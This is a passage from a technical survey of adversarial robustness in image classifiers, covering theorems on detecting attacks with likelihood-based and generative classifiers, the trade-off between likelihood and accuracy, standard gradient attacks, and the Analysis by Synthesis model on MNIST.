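People who argue for likelihood-based detection assume that an attack pushes an image off the data manifold. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) tested this assumption in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (first titled *Adversarial Spheres*), using data whose manifold has a simple formula. The data lie on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to tell which sphere a point came from. A network trained on 50 million points made no errors on 20 million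 test points.

They then attacked the network with a gradient search that returned the altered point to its original sphere after every step, so the point kept its true class and density. The search still found errors, at an average distance of 0.18 from points on the inner sphere. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

Their theorem assumes that the data are uniform on a sphere in n dimensions and that a model mislabels a share μ of them. Whatever the model, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is then at most about

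Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The proof uses an isoperimetric inequality. Among all error sets of a given size, the one farthest from the other points on average is a cap around a pole. In high dimensions nearly all of a sphere's area lies close to the equator, so even a cap with 1% of the area reaches almost that far. With 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1% gives a distance of about 0.10. Cutting the error rate to one in ten million raises it only to 0.23.

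Gilmer and colleagues conclude that nothing about an adversarial example on this dataset could reveal tampering. Fetaya and colleagues object, first, that a detector uses the model's density, which can fall even where the true density does not. Suppose a model gives ordinary points a log-likelihood of about −100 nats, but gives an attacked point −400 under the right class and −390 under the wrong one. The model chooses the wrong label, but the detector rejects the point because its log-likelihood is 290 nats below normal. Their second objection is that the networks in the experiment were discriminative, so the results do not show which kind of mistake a generative model would make.

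The other objection is that the two spheres do not overlap, so KL(q‖p) is infinite for any model that mislabels some of the data. Proposition 1 avoids this problem by letting the classes overlap.

In a second experiment from the same paper, Gilmer and colleagues initialised a simpler network at a solution with no errors and continued to train it. The average loss fell, but the worst-case loss rose, and after 1,000 steps the attack found errors again. Maximum likelihood also optimises an average, so it gives no more protection against rare errors than this training did.

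The theorem may not carry over to images. For MNIST, the same researchers constructed an error set that contains 1% of the data but lies at an average distance of 6.59 from the data. For an ordinary convolutional network with a 0.7% error rate, the average distance to an error was only 1.3. The geometry of MNIST therefore does not force errors to be as close to the data as they are in practice.

### Concentration of measure

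The theorem on spheres is an example of concentration of measure. In many high-dimensional distributions, nearly all points lie within a short distance of any set that has at least half the probability. If no label covers more than half the data, then for each label, the inputs with other labels form such a set, so nearly every input is close to one with a different label.

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, apply this to images that a generator g produces from a code z of d independent Gaussian numbers. They assume that g is smooth, so that codes a distance t apart give images at most ω(t) apart. If no label covers more than half the distribution, then for any classifier the share of images that a change of size ω(t) or less can move to another label is at least

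1 − √(π/2) e^(−t²/2)

The proof applies the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality to the set of codes with other labels, which gives a minimum probability that a code lies within distance t of that set. At t = 2 this probability is at least 83%, while a typical code has a length of about √d, where d is the dimension of the code space. The smoothness of the generator g then limits how much the image changes when the code moves that distance. The altered image is also an output of g, so it stays on the data manifold.

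For CIFAR-10, they used a generator with 100-number codes and estimated its smoothness. Under the resulting bound, a perturbation of at most a tenth of the image's L2 norm changes the label for a quarter of images. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a typical image has a norm of roughly 30, so the maximum is about 3. That is larger than 1.74, the largest L2 change possible under an L-infinity limit of 8/255, and it might alter what the image shows. For an adversarially trained network, meaning one trained on attacked images, a perturbation of only 0.2% of the norm was enough to change the label. The bound therefore allows classifiers about fifty times more robust than that one.

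The argument by Fawzi and colleagues extends to detectors, which their paper does not consider. Suppose there are ten equal classes and the detector rejects 5% of clean images, spread evenly over the classes. For each class, accepted images with other labels still make up 85.5% of the probability, and the same inequality applies to them. Without a detector, 90% of images are within a distance of 1.04 in code space of an image with another label. With the detector, 90% of accepted images are within 1.29 of an accepted image with another label. Rejection helps little here because a usable detector can reject only a small part of the data.

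The theorem assumes one smooth generator for all classes, but a class-conditional model uses a different generating function for each class. *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models* (2020) proves bounds for the conditional case. It also finds a large gap between the theoretical limit and the robustness of existing classifiers on two image benchmarks.

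Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, do without a generator. They assume that pixel values lie between 0 and 1 and that the density of a class never exceeds U times the uniform density. Take a class whose label covers at most half the volume of the pixel cube. A random member of that class is either misclassified or within L2 distance ε of a point with another label, with probability at least

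1 − U e^(−πε²) / (2πε)

Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* that the published theorem has 2π in the exponent, but its proof gives π. The proof again starts from the region with other labels, which fills at least half the cube. An isoperimetric inequality limits the volume of points farther than ε from this region, and multiplying that limit by U gives a limit on the class's probability of being that far away. If U is 1, at least 99.3% of inputs are within a distance of 1 of the region, while the diagonal of a 3,072-dimensional cube is 55.

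Real image classes are much less spread out than that. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues enclosed the images of each class in a box aligned with the main directions of variation and computed its volume. For photographs of vegetable seeds, the average volume was about e^(−0.80n) at 32×32 and e^(−2.91n) at 96×96, where n is the number of pixel values. If a class fits in such a box, U is at least one divided by the box's volume.

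With the 32×32 figure, the bound applies only when the mean squared change per pixel value exceeds about 0.25. Replacing every pixel with mid-grey changes an image by no more than that. Successful attacks in the study typically needed changes of between 0.000001 and 0.0001, so the bound does not explain them. The volume estimates are rough because some classes had only 300 original photographs, which the researchers supplemented with rotated, cropped and similarly altered copies. But the estimated exponent would have to be thousands of times too large for the bound to apply to these attacks.

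A class with a small volume can still be hard to defend, because classes must also be far enough apart. The study could not test whether they are. In practice, attacks needed a smaller change per pixel as resolution rose. For an adversarially trained network on the seed images, the mean squared change that was enough for attacks to succeed on 90% of images fell from 0.00024 at 64×64 to 0.00004 at 400×400. The total L2 length of the perturbation still rose from about 1.7 to 4.6 because there were many more pixels to change.

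Shafahi and colleagues also show that robustness does not depend on dimension alone. If every MNIST pixel becomes a block of b×b identical pixels, the fundamental limit stays the same if the L2 budget also grows by a factor of b. MNIST enlarged to 56×56 has about as many values per image as CIFAR-10, but CIFAR-10 was far easier to attack. They attribute this to the greater variety of CIFAR-10 images, which implies a smaller U.

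### Detection as classification at half the distance

The cube theorem applies only to classifiers that label every point. Shafahi and colleagues note that a classifier might escape the theorem's limit by answering "don't know" over most of the cube, as a likelihood threshold does. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that this option can at most double the distance over which robustness is possible.

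The theorem holds for any distance that satisfies the triangle inequality. A classifier with a detector is robust at distance ε on an input if it labels the clean input correctly and detects or correctly labels every perturbed version within ε. Given such a classifier that is robust at ε on some share of inputs, one can construct a classifier with no reject option that is robust at ε/2 on at least the same share.

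The new classifier returns the detector's label for any point that the detector accepts. If the detector rejects a point, the classifier searches within ε/2 of it for any accepted point and returns that point's label. Suppose an attacker has moved x by at most ε/2. The search will find an accepted point, because x itself is in range and the detector accepts it. Any accepted point the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x. The detector accepts no wrong labels within that distance, so the returned label is correct. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect k errors can correct k/2.

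The new classifier is impractical because, for a neural network, the search is a non-convex optimisation problem that no efficient method is guaranteed to solve. But the construction uses no extra training data and adds computation only at test time. Tramèr argues that data, rather than computing power, seems to limit robust classifiers. Adversarial training already reaches 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images. A detector that performed far better than the best classifiers do at half the distance would therefore be a surprising breakthrough in classification too.

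Tramèr examined 14 published detectors and found that 12 implied a breakthrough in robust classification, including the generative-classifier detector of Li and colleagues. Their reported error rates on CIFAR-10 imply at least 80% robust accuracy with detection at an L-infinity distance of 26/255. The best available classifier reached 44% robust accuracy at half that distance. This does not prove the detection result wrong, but most of the 14 papers had tested only fixed attacks, and stronger attacks later broke several of the detectors.

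With a likelihood detector, the search is for a nearby image whose likelihood is above the threshold. PixelDefend similarly shifts an image towards higher likelihood before classifying it. If the search returns a wrong label, the image found is an undetected adversarial example within ε of the clean image, so anyone who has the clean image can use the search to test the detector.

A converse theorem shows how to turn a classifier that is robust at ε/2 into a detector that is robust at ε. The detector rejects any input that has a differently labelled point within ε/2, so it also rejects clean images on which the classifier is not robust. Results for certified methods, which prove robustness for each input, fit this pattern closely. The best certified detector covered 37% of CIFAR-10 images at 8/255, and the best certified classifier covered 39% at 4/255.

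The reduction also extends impossibility results from classifiers to detectors. If no classifier can be robust at distance ε, no detector can be robust at 2ε. (The paper gives ε/2, but its theorem supports only 2ε.) Allowing the answer "don't know" can therefore at most double the distance limit set by the cube theorem. This makes no difference for real images, because the cube theorem is already too weak to imply anything about them.

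### Density depends on the choice of coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh question whether density is the right score even when the model knows it exactly. A density is probability per unit of volume, so it depends on the coordinates. In one dimension, if z is an invertible function of x, then

p(z) = p(x) / |dz/dx|

Stretching a region lowers its density and squeezing it raises the density. Suppose x lies between 0 and 1 and has density 2x. Re-expressing it as x² or x⁴ loses no information, but it changes the densities:

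| Input | Density of x | Density of x² | Density of x⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 | 50 |
| x = 0.9 | 1.8 | 1 | 0.62 |

A detector that rejects the least likely 5% of inputs rejects those with x below 0.22 in the original coordinates. If it uses x⁴ instead, it rejects those with x above 0.97. If it uses x², it can't rank inputs by likelihood, because they all have the same density. Such a change of coordinates is realistic, since image files commonly store brightness on a curve much like a power function.

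Le Lan and Dinh prove a general version for any density that is positive throughout a convex space. For any continuous score that stays above some positive number, some continuous, invertible change of coordinates makes the new density equal to that score at every input. The proof stretches a single coordinate by the ratio of the old density to the chosen score. In two or more dimensions, another change of coordinates can swap the densities of any two inputs while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. Mapping the data to a standard Gaussian, as a normalizing flow does, therefore does not determine which inputs are abnormal. The typicality test has the same weakness because it depends only on density.

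The stretching factor at a given input is the same for every class, so it cancels in Bayes' rule and the generative classifier's label stays the same. Divergence detection is also unaffected, but the change can alter the results of marginal and logit detection.

Le Lan and Dinh suggest scoring inputs by a ratio of two densities, p(x) divided by a background density that describes the anomalies. The stretching factor cancels in this ratio too, but someone has to choose the background. An ordinary density threshold amounts to choosing a uniform background, which assumes that anomalies are spread evenly over all pixel arrays, but adversarial examples all lie close to clean images.

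### Abnormal inputs of an unknown kind

Choosing a background density means making an assumption about the anomalies. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, proved that no method can guarantee better than random performance without such an assumption. For example, suppose a detector rejects 5% of normal inputs, and the abnormal inputs have the same distribution as the normal inputs it accepts. The detector then rejects no abnormal inputs, while rejecting 5% of all inputs at random would catch 5% of them. This argument applies to every detection rule, whether or not it uses likelihood.

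Zhang and colleagues nevertheless argue that generative models assign high likelihoods to some foreign images because the models are inaccurate. Le Lan and Dinh point out that this explanation assumes normal and abnormal inputs never overlap. An exact density would then be zero at every abnormal input, so any failure would come from errors in the model. Le Lan and Dinh doubt the assumption because adding even slight Gaussian noise to the data gives every pixel array a positive density.

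Even without overlap, a detector has to learn from a finite sample of normal inputs. Fang, Li and Liu (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, derive a necessary condition for such learning and prove that several settings violate it, though they note that some of those settings may not arise in practice. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, disprove one of the group's conjectures and show that separate supports are not enough for learning, even if the number of training samples may depend on the distribution. Any finite sample is consistent with infinitely many pairs of normal and abnormal distributions, and an unseen point may be normal under some pairs and abnormal under others.

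Stronger assumptions make learning possible. If normal and abnormal inputs are always more than a distance τ apart, the detector can accept everything within τ of a training example. This rule never accepts an abnormal input, and with enough data it accepts nearly all normal ones. If the normal data also fit within a known diameter, Garov and Chaudhuri can state in advance how many samples are enough. They obtain similar results when the supports are separate and one of the two densities varies smoothly.

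The distance assumption does not suit adversarial examples, which are designed to be close to normal images. A detector that accepts everything within τ of a training image also accepts every attack that changes that image by less than τ. This is safe only if the classifier labels all the points within τ correctly, which would make the detector unnecessary for those points.

### Data, model, rule or attacker

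The results place the difficulty in different parts of the problem, so they call for different remedies:

| Result | Main source of the limit | What would avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Proposition 1 | The model's errors, combined with the shape of the data | A model accurate at every input it accepts |
| Gilmer and colleagues | The model's errors, combined with the shape of the data | A model with no errors |
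| Fawzi and colleagues | The data | Images that no smooth generator with long codes can produce |
| Shafahi and colleagues | The data | Classes that occupy a tiny volume, as real ones appear to |
| Tramèr | The attacker's budget | A robust classifier at half the distance |
| Le Lan and Dinh | The detection rule | A ratio to a well-chosen background density |
| Zhang and colleagues, Garov and Chaudhuri | The freedom to choose abnormal inputs | Known limits on what the abnormal inputs can be |

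Even a model with the exact density would face the problems of coordinates and unknown anomalies, which matter most for average-case outliers and for images from outside the classes. But it would label every unambiguous input correctly, so it would have almost no adversarial examples to detect. An attacker also has less freedom than the no-free-lunch theorems allow, because the altered input must stay within the budget and receive a wrong label. None of these theorems therefore rules out detecting attacks on real images. Whether a trained model can detect these attacks depends on how its likelihoods behave near those images.

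## How little likelihood training depends on the label

Maximum likelihood training scores a model almost entirely on how well it predicts images, so the label has very little effect on the score. A model can therefore reach an excellent likelihood while barely distinguishing the classes. Such a model classifies images less accurately, and it can assign an image almost the same likelihood with a wrong label as with the right one.

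### What the label is worth

The training objective for a model q splits into an image term and a label term:

average of −log q(x,y) = average of −log q(x) + average of −log q(y|x)

A model that ignores the label and gives each of C classes probability 1/C has a label term of log C. For a perfect classifier on unambiguous images, the term is zero. Learning the labels can therefore lower the term by at most log C compared with ignoring them. Fetaya and colleagues use this limit to explain why models with good likelihoods can be poor classifiers.

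For ten classes, the label accounts for at most log C = 3.3 bits. One of their flows reaches 3.53 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10, or about 10,800 bits per image. The label is therefore at most 0.03% of the total, or 0.001 bits per dimension, which is too small to show when papers round to two decimal places.

*Conditional Image Generation with PixelCNN Decoders* (2016) contains an early version of this calculation for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The label carries about 10 bits, or 0.003 bits per dimension for a 32×32 image. Giving the model the label made little difference to the likelihood but greatly improved the images it generated, which shows that the model had learned something about the classes that its likelihood hardly reflected.

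The same limit applies to KL divergence. A model with the exact density of CIFAR-10 images that gave all ten labels equal probability for every image would have a KL(p‖q) of at most 2.3 nats, although its classification accuracy would be no better than chance.

Learning the labels can even make the objective worse, because the penalty for a confident mistake has no upper limit. Suppose a classifier is right and certain on 95% of images, but gives the correct label a probability of 10^(−30) on the rest. Each mistake adds about 100 bits to the loss, so the label term averages 5 bits, compared with only 3.3 bits for a model that ignores the label.

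### Accuracy under plain training

Fetaya and colleagues trained flows and a version of PixelCNN++, an improved PixelCNN, with and without extra weight on the label. These are their results on CIFAR-10:

| Model | Training | Accuracy | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow | Plain likelihood | 56.8% | 3.47 |
| Flow | Reweighted label loss | 83.2% | 3.54 |
| Flow | Split prior | 84.0% | 3.53 |
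| PixelCNN++ | Plain likelihood | 25.48% | 3.05 |
| PixelCNN++ | Reweighted label loss | 85.78% | 3.34 |

The plain PixelCNN++ has the best likelihood in the table and the worst accuracy. Its design may be partly responsible, because the class affects only the last step of each pixel's prediction, where it selects one of ten simple distributions. (The flows also model extra channels of random noise, so their likelihoods are not exactly comparable with those of other models.)

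Ardizzone, Rother and colleagues (2020), in *Training Normalizing Flows with the Information Bottleneck for Competitive Generative Classification*, explain what goes wrong inside a flow. For an image of class y, whose Gaussian in the space of z has its centre at μ(y), the part of the plain loss that depends on the centres is

½ ‖z − μ(y)‖²

The plain loss pulls the image's z and the centre of its own class together but doesn't push z away from the centres of the other classes, so the centres tend to collapse together. The label term alone would push z away from the other centres, because the denominator in Bayes' rule contains every class, but the image term cancels that push.

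The simplest remedy is to give the label term more weight. The reweighted loss for the flow is

−log q(x|y) / D − log q(y|x)

where D is the number of values in the image, 3,072 for CIFAR-10. Multiplying by D shows that the label term now counts about 3,000 times as much as before. The cost of ignoring the label rises from 3.3 bits to about 10,200, which is close to the cost of the image itself.

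The other remedy, the split prior, gives the class its own small part of z. In the basic flow, the class Gaussians cover every coordinate of z, including the many that describe background and texture. The split prior divides z into a small block z₁ and a large remainder z₂:

q(z|y) = q(z₁|y) q(z₂|z₁,y)

The block z₁ has one coordinate per class, and its Gaussian is centred on a vector with a 1 in the position of class y and 0 elsewhere. The mean and variance of z₂ depend on z₁ and y. Training can then put the extra label weight on z₁ alone, treating its coordinates like the logits of an ordinary classifier. This lets z₂ describe the rest of the image. On MNIST, the split prior reached 99.3% accuracy at 1.00 bits per dimension, compared with 99.0% at 1.10 for reweighting and 96.9% at 0.95 for plain training.

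On CIFAR-10, the split prior increases the negative log-likelihood by 0.06 bits per dimension compared with plain training. This is about 184 bits per image, more than fifty times the largest reduction that knowing the label could give. Choosing between the two flows by likelihood would therefore favor the plainly trained one, which mislabels 43% of images.

Fetaya and colleagues also tried to soften the penalty for confident mistakes, because they suspected it pushed the classes together. Replacing the Gaussians with distributions more tolerant of outliers made no significant difference. They also had little success with treating the training labels as slightly uncertain, or with adding a loss from generative adversarial networks, which proved very hard to train.

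Joint energy-based models, which use the logits of an ordinary classifier as unnormalised log joint likelihoods, can have the same imbalance as flows. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues, 2026) splits the objective of these energy-based models in the same way. The gradients of the two terms could differ in size by orders of magnitude, which destabilised training, so the paper rescales the image gradient to the size of the label gradient before mixing them.

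### An ordinary image with the wrong label

Even an accurate generative classifier may fail to treat a wrongly labelled image as an outlier. For the correct class to have probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough that its log-likelihood exceeds that of every other class by

log C + log[(1 − δ)/δ]

With ten classes and δ = 0.00001, this is 13.8 nats, or about 20 bits. (Fetaya and colleagues give the value as about 6, which is correct in base-10 logarithms.) A model can therefore assign 99.999% probability to the label "cat" for a picture whose log-likelihood is only 0.0065 bits per dimension lower under "dog" than under "cat".

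The likelihoods of clean images differ by far more than the 20-bit drop caused by a wrong label. About a fifth of clean CIFAR-10 images fail the detection threshold of 4.0 bits per dimension, and each of these is at least 1,400 bits less likely than the average, so the drop is impossible to notice. When the researchers plotted the likelihoods of test images under the correct class and under the most likely wrong class, the gap was much smaller than the variation between images.

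This threshold would detect a wrong label on an average image only if the model made the image about 1,400 bits less likely under that label. The model would then give the wrong class a probability below 10^(−400). Such confidence would be too harmful to a model with 84% accuracy, because if it were equally confident in its mistakes, they would add more than 200 bits to the average loss.

A defender could still find mislabelled clean images by comparing the class likelihoods directly, since the likelihood under the correct class would be 20 bits higher. But that comparison is classification, which is what an attack reverses. The attacker has to shift the difference between two class likelihoods by about 20 bits, while an average image can become 1,400 bits less likely before the detector rejects it. The likelihood threshold is therefore loose enough to allow this shift, though these figures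 do not prove that a small perturbation can produce it.

### The trade-off between accuracy and likelihood

Ardizzone and colleagues studied the balance between the two terms systematically. They started from the information bottleneck, a principle for keeping the information in an input that helps predict the label while limiting the rest. For a flow, and with very little noise added to the input, their loss amounts to

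−log q(x) − β log q(y|x)

Setting β to 1 gives plain likelihood training. Setting it to D gives almost exactly the reweighted loss above, although the two groups derived it differently. On CIFAR-10 the results were:

| Training | Accuracy | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Plain likelihood | 38.25% | 4.81 |
| Plain likelihood, class centres fixed apart | 59.96% | 4.83 |
| Balanced, β = D | 89.73% | 5.25 |
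| Label term only | 91.28% | 17.27 |
| Discriminative, same invertible network | 90.78% | – |
| Discriminative, ordinary ResNet | 93.49% | – |

The invertible network loses only about one percentage point of accuracy when balanced training replaces discriminative training. Much of the remaining gap to the ResNet, a standard image classifier, therefore seems to come from the restriction to invertible steps. The paper describes the loss in likelihood as about 10%, but this loss is 0.45 bits per dimension, or nearly 1,400 bits per image.

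Better classification did not bring better outlier detection. The typicality test was applied to single images from four sources: CIFAR-10 images with rotated colours, CIFAR-10 images with added noise, coloured line drawings, and ImageNet photographs reduced to 32×32. The average AUC, which is 50 for random guessing, fell from 73.9 under plain training to 68.8 under balanced training. Detection improved for rotated colours but worsened for noise and drawings. None of the flows scored above 56 on the ImageNet photographs, whose statistics resemble those of CIFAR-10.

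Mackowiak, Köthe and colleagues (2020), in *Generative Classifiers as a Basis for Trustworthy Image Classification*, found the same trade-off on full-size ImageNet pictures. As they increased the weight on the label, accuracy rose from 67.30% to 76.18%, while the likelihood worsened from 4.34 to 22.68 bits per dimension. Removing the image term raised accuracy only to 76.27% and worsened the likelihood to 47.01. A standard ResNet-50 reached 77.40% accuracy.

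The likelihood objective does not require this trade-off, although these results made it look like a general property of generative classifiers. The true distribution of images and labels has the highest possible average likelihood and also gives the best possible labels, so any trade-off must come from the limits of the models or their training.

Zimmermann, Schott and colleagues (2021) provide the counterexample in *Score-Based Generative Classifiers*. A score-based model is a continuous-time diffusion model that turns an image into noise by following a differential equation. The likelihood comes from the final noise and the accumulated change in volume, much as in a flow. The researchers trained one network for all ten classes, with the label as an input, because a separate model for each class would have had only a tenth of the data and overfitted.

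Their classifier reached 95.04% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 3.11 bits per dimension, with no additional label loss. It beat the flows on both measures and came within half a percentage point of a comparable discriminative network, which scored 95.42%. (Their comparison also lists the 67.30% result of Mackowiak and colleagues under CIFAR-10, but that figure is for ImageNet.)

Knowing the label can still improve this classifier's log-likelihood by at most log C, or 3.3 bits per image. This limits how much likelihood training rewards a model for learning the classes, but it does not limit how well the model can learn them. Despite its high accuracy, the classifier was not robust, and attacks succeeded on every image tested.

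### Accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Recent generative classifiers come close to discriminative ones on much harder data, though some still need extra training to make better use of the label. *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* tests an autoregressive model that predicts an image from coarse to fine. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, its accuracy was 83.30%, compared with 91.90% for a ResNet-50. The paper suggests that likelihood training underuses the label, so it fine-tunes the model to raise an image's likelihood under the right class and lower it under a wrong one. Plain likelihood training does not directly separate classes in this way. Fine-tuning raised accuracy to 88.68%.

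However, a change unrelated to the label helped almost as much. Averaging the likelihood over several slightly disturbed copies of the image raised accuracy to 88.26% without any fine-tuning. The model works on tokens, which are discrete codes for parts of the image, and a barely visible disturbance could change 69% of them. Noise in the likelihoods may therefore explain as much of the shortfall as the model's weak dependence on the label does.

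*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* compares generative and discriminative classifiers trained from scratch on five datasets. When the test data resembled the training data, the generative classifiers scored higher on three of the datasets. On satellite images, for example, they scored 62.8%, against 52.1% for the best discriminative method. They scored clearly lower on online comments, where the same network scored 91.4% when trained to predict the label from the text, but 79.8% when trained to predict the text from the label.

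The strongest ImageNet result here comes from Sudakov, Babenko and Baranchuk (2026), in *Revisiting Autoregressive Models for Generative Image Classification*. Their model, trained without a separate label loss, can predict an image's tokens in any order. Averaging its log-likelihoods over 20 random orders gave 81.3% accuracy, compared with 77.2% for a diffusion classifier and 82.7% for DINOv2, a leading discriminative method, all at similar model sizes.

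Working with tokens may help because it removes much of the detail that otherwise outweighs the label. The model describes each picture with 256 tokens from a vocabulary of 16,384, so encoding a picture takes at most 3,584 bits, even with no prediction. The 10 bits of an ImageNet label are therefore at least 0.28% of the total. For the full-size pictures of Mackowiak and colleagues, they are about 0.003% of the bits used by the best flow.

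The score that labels images most accurately is not always the best estimate of their likelihood. Sudakov and colleagues average the logarithms of the likelihoods under different orders, which gives a lower bound on the log-likelihood. When they averaged the likelihoods themselves, which estimates the log-likelihood directly, accuracy fell from 81.3% to 76.0%. Diffusion classifiers also label images more accurately with equal weights on all noise levels than with the weights that give the true ELBO. A defender may therefore need one score to label images and another to decide which are too unlikely to accept.

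## Attack experiments on MNIST and two-class images

Most of the evidence in favour of generative classifiers comes from MNIST. A model published in 2018 still labelled 80% of test digits correctly after every L2 attack its designers tried, but only 8% after L-infinity attacks. A second design also did well in its first tests, but attacks tailored to it later succeeded almost every time.

### How the attacks work

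Most attacks follow the gradient of a loss L(x, y), which is large when the classifier gives the correct label y a low probability. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step. It moves every pixel by the full budget ε, up or down, whichever raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε sign(∇L(x, y))

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size α. After each step, it brings the image back inside the budget if it has gone outside:

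x ← Proj[x + α sign(∇L(x, y))]

For L-infinity attacks, the projection Proj clips each pixel to within ε of its original value. PGD usually starts from a random point within this range, because different starting points can lead to different adversarial examples. The momentum iterative method (MIM) is similar to PGD but accumulates gradients over successive steps.

The Carlini–Wagner attack has no fixed budget. It searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, by maximising

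L(x′, y) − λ‖x′ − x‖

The weight λ determines how much the size of the perturbation counts. The attack repeats the search with different values of λ and keeps the smallest perturbation that works.

The boundary attack uses only the classifier's output label, so it needs no gradient. It starts from an image that already has the wrong label, often random noise, and moves it gradually towards the original. It keeps only the steps that leave the label wrong.

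A gradient attack can fail even when the classifier is not robust. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes three causes: the gradient may be missing or incorrect, depend on randomness at test time, or vanish or explode in a very deep computation. Generative classifiers are prone to these problems because many search for a hidden code, or sample several, each time they classify an image. In such cases, an attacker can estimate the gradient numerically by changing the input slightly and measuring how the class scores change.

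### Analysis by Synthesis

Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST*, introduced a classifier called Analysis by Synthesis (ABS). It consists of ten variational autoencoders, each trained on images of a single digit. To classify an image x, ABS searches each autoencoder for the code z that best reproduces it. The score of class c is, up to a constant,

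max over z of [ −‖G(z) − x‖² / (2σ²) − ‖z‖² / 2 ]

G(z) is the image that the autoencoder for class c generates from the code z. The first term penalises a poor reconstruction, and σ controls how heavily. The second term penalises an unusual code. The score is used in place of the ELBO, and the classifier assigns the class with the highest score.

Schott and colleagues use the encoder, the network that normally proposes codes, only during training, because an attacker could fool it like any other network. At test time, they try 8,000 random codes for each of the ten digits and improve each digit's best code with 50 steps of gradient descent. Classifying one image therefore takes 80,000 trial reconstructions and 500 gradient steps.

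ABS adds a small constant to each class's exponentiated score before normalising, so an image that is unlikely under every class gets nearly equal probabilities for all ten digits rather than being rejected outright. A test of this started from noise and altered it to raise the probability of a chosen digit. Ordinary and adversarially trained networks became highly confident about unrecognisable images, but ABS did not.

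A second version, Binary ABS, first rounds every pixel to 0 or 1. The table gives the share of test digits that each model still labelled correctly after all the attacks in a given norm. CNN stands for convolutional neural network, the usual kind of image classifier.

| Model | L2 budget 1.5 | L-infinity budget 0.3 | L0 budget 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 8% | 0% | 19% |
| CNN with rounded pixels | 3% | 64% | 38% |
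| Nearest neighbour | 53% | 22% | 34% |
| Adversarially trained network | 35% | 88% | 0% |
| ABS | 80% | 8% | 78% |
| Binary ABS | 39% | 77% | 82% |

On clean digits, ABS and Binary ABS both reach 99.0%, about the same as the CNN.

ABS is weak against L-infinity attacks because it scores an image by its squared L2 distance from a reconstruction. Changing all 784 pixels by 0.3 produces an L2 change of 8.4, more than five times the L2 budget in the table.

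Rounding removes most of that change, because a shift of 0.3 cannot move a fully black or white pixel past 0.5. It also helps other classifiers, raising the CNN's accuracy from 0% to 64%. So most of Binary ABS's 77% may come from rounding, and the generative model may add only 13 points.

Rounding makes ABS easier to attack in L2. An attacker with a budget of 1.5 can raise nine black pixels to 0.5, and rounding then turns all nine white, which doubles the length of the change. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, also points out that the rounded version works only on greyscale images.

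The L-infinity ranking depends on the perturbation budget. The adversarially trained network beats Binary ABS at 0.3, the perturbation size used in its training. But the median perturbation needed to fool it was 0.34, compared with 0.44 for Binary ABS, and a budget of 0.35 would have strongly favoured Binary ABS.

### A lower bound for each image

Besides attacking the model, Schott and colleagues derived a lower bound on the perturbation needed to change the label of a particular image.

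Suppose ABS labels an image x correctly. Let z* be the best code for x under the correct class, and let r be the distance from x to the image generated from z*. For some wrong class, let d be the distance from x to the closest image that class's autoencoder can generate. An attacker moves x by at most ε in L2.

The code z* is still available after the attack, and its reconstruction is at most r + ε from the altered image. The score of the correct class is therefore at least

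−(r + ε)² / (2σ²) − ‖z*‖² / 2

Every image that the wrong autoencoder can generate is still at least d − ε away, provided ε is smaller than d. At best, its code has no penalty. The score of the wrong class is therefore at most

−(d − ε)² / (2σ²)

The label cannot change to this class while the first expression is larger than the second. Solving for ε gives

ε < (d − r)/2 − σ²‖z*‖² / [2(d + r)]

The bound for the image is the smallest value over the nine wrong classes. For example, if r is 2, d is 4 and the last term is negligible, no perturbation shorter than 1 can change the label.

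The paper prints a different final formula, which does not follow from its two inequalities. The printed formula appears to be missing a square and a factor of σ². If the reported averages were computed with it, they would need recalculating.

Those averages are 0.690 for ABS and 0.601 for Binary ABS. An earlier method guaranteed an average of 0.48 at the same clean accuracy. For L-infinity perturbations, a similar argument gives a median bound of 0.06, while the median perturbation that attacks found for ABS was 0.23.

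The bound would be a certificate only if d were the true minimum over all codes, but the researchers estimate d by search. If the search misses a better code, the bound comes out too high. Repeating the calculation with different random seeds gave an error of only about 0.005 in the average, which suggests the search is reliable. The derivation also leaves out rounding, which can turn a tiny change to a mid-grey pixel into a full change from black to white.

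This guarantee can hold even if the model's density is inaccurate, but it requires the wrong autoencoders to reproduce the image poorly for every code they could use. A small KL divergence does not ensure this, as Proposition 1 showed.

### Did missing gradients flatter the model?

Because ABS finds each code by search, an attacker can't compute the model's gradients in the usual way. Schott and colleagues acknowledge that this might give the model an unfair advantage. To compensate, they ran gradient attacks using numerical estimates of the gradients, as well as the boundary attack, which needs no gradients.

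They also designed latent descent, an attack for ABS. It finds the most likely wrong class, computes that class's best reconstruction of the image, and moves the image 1% of the way towards it. It repeats this until the label changes, then reduces the perturbation as far as possible.

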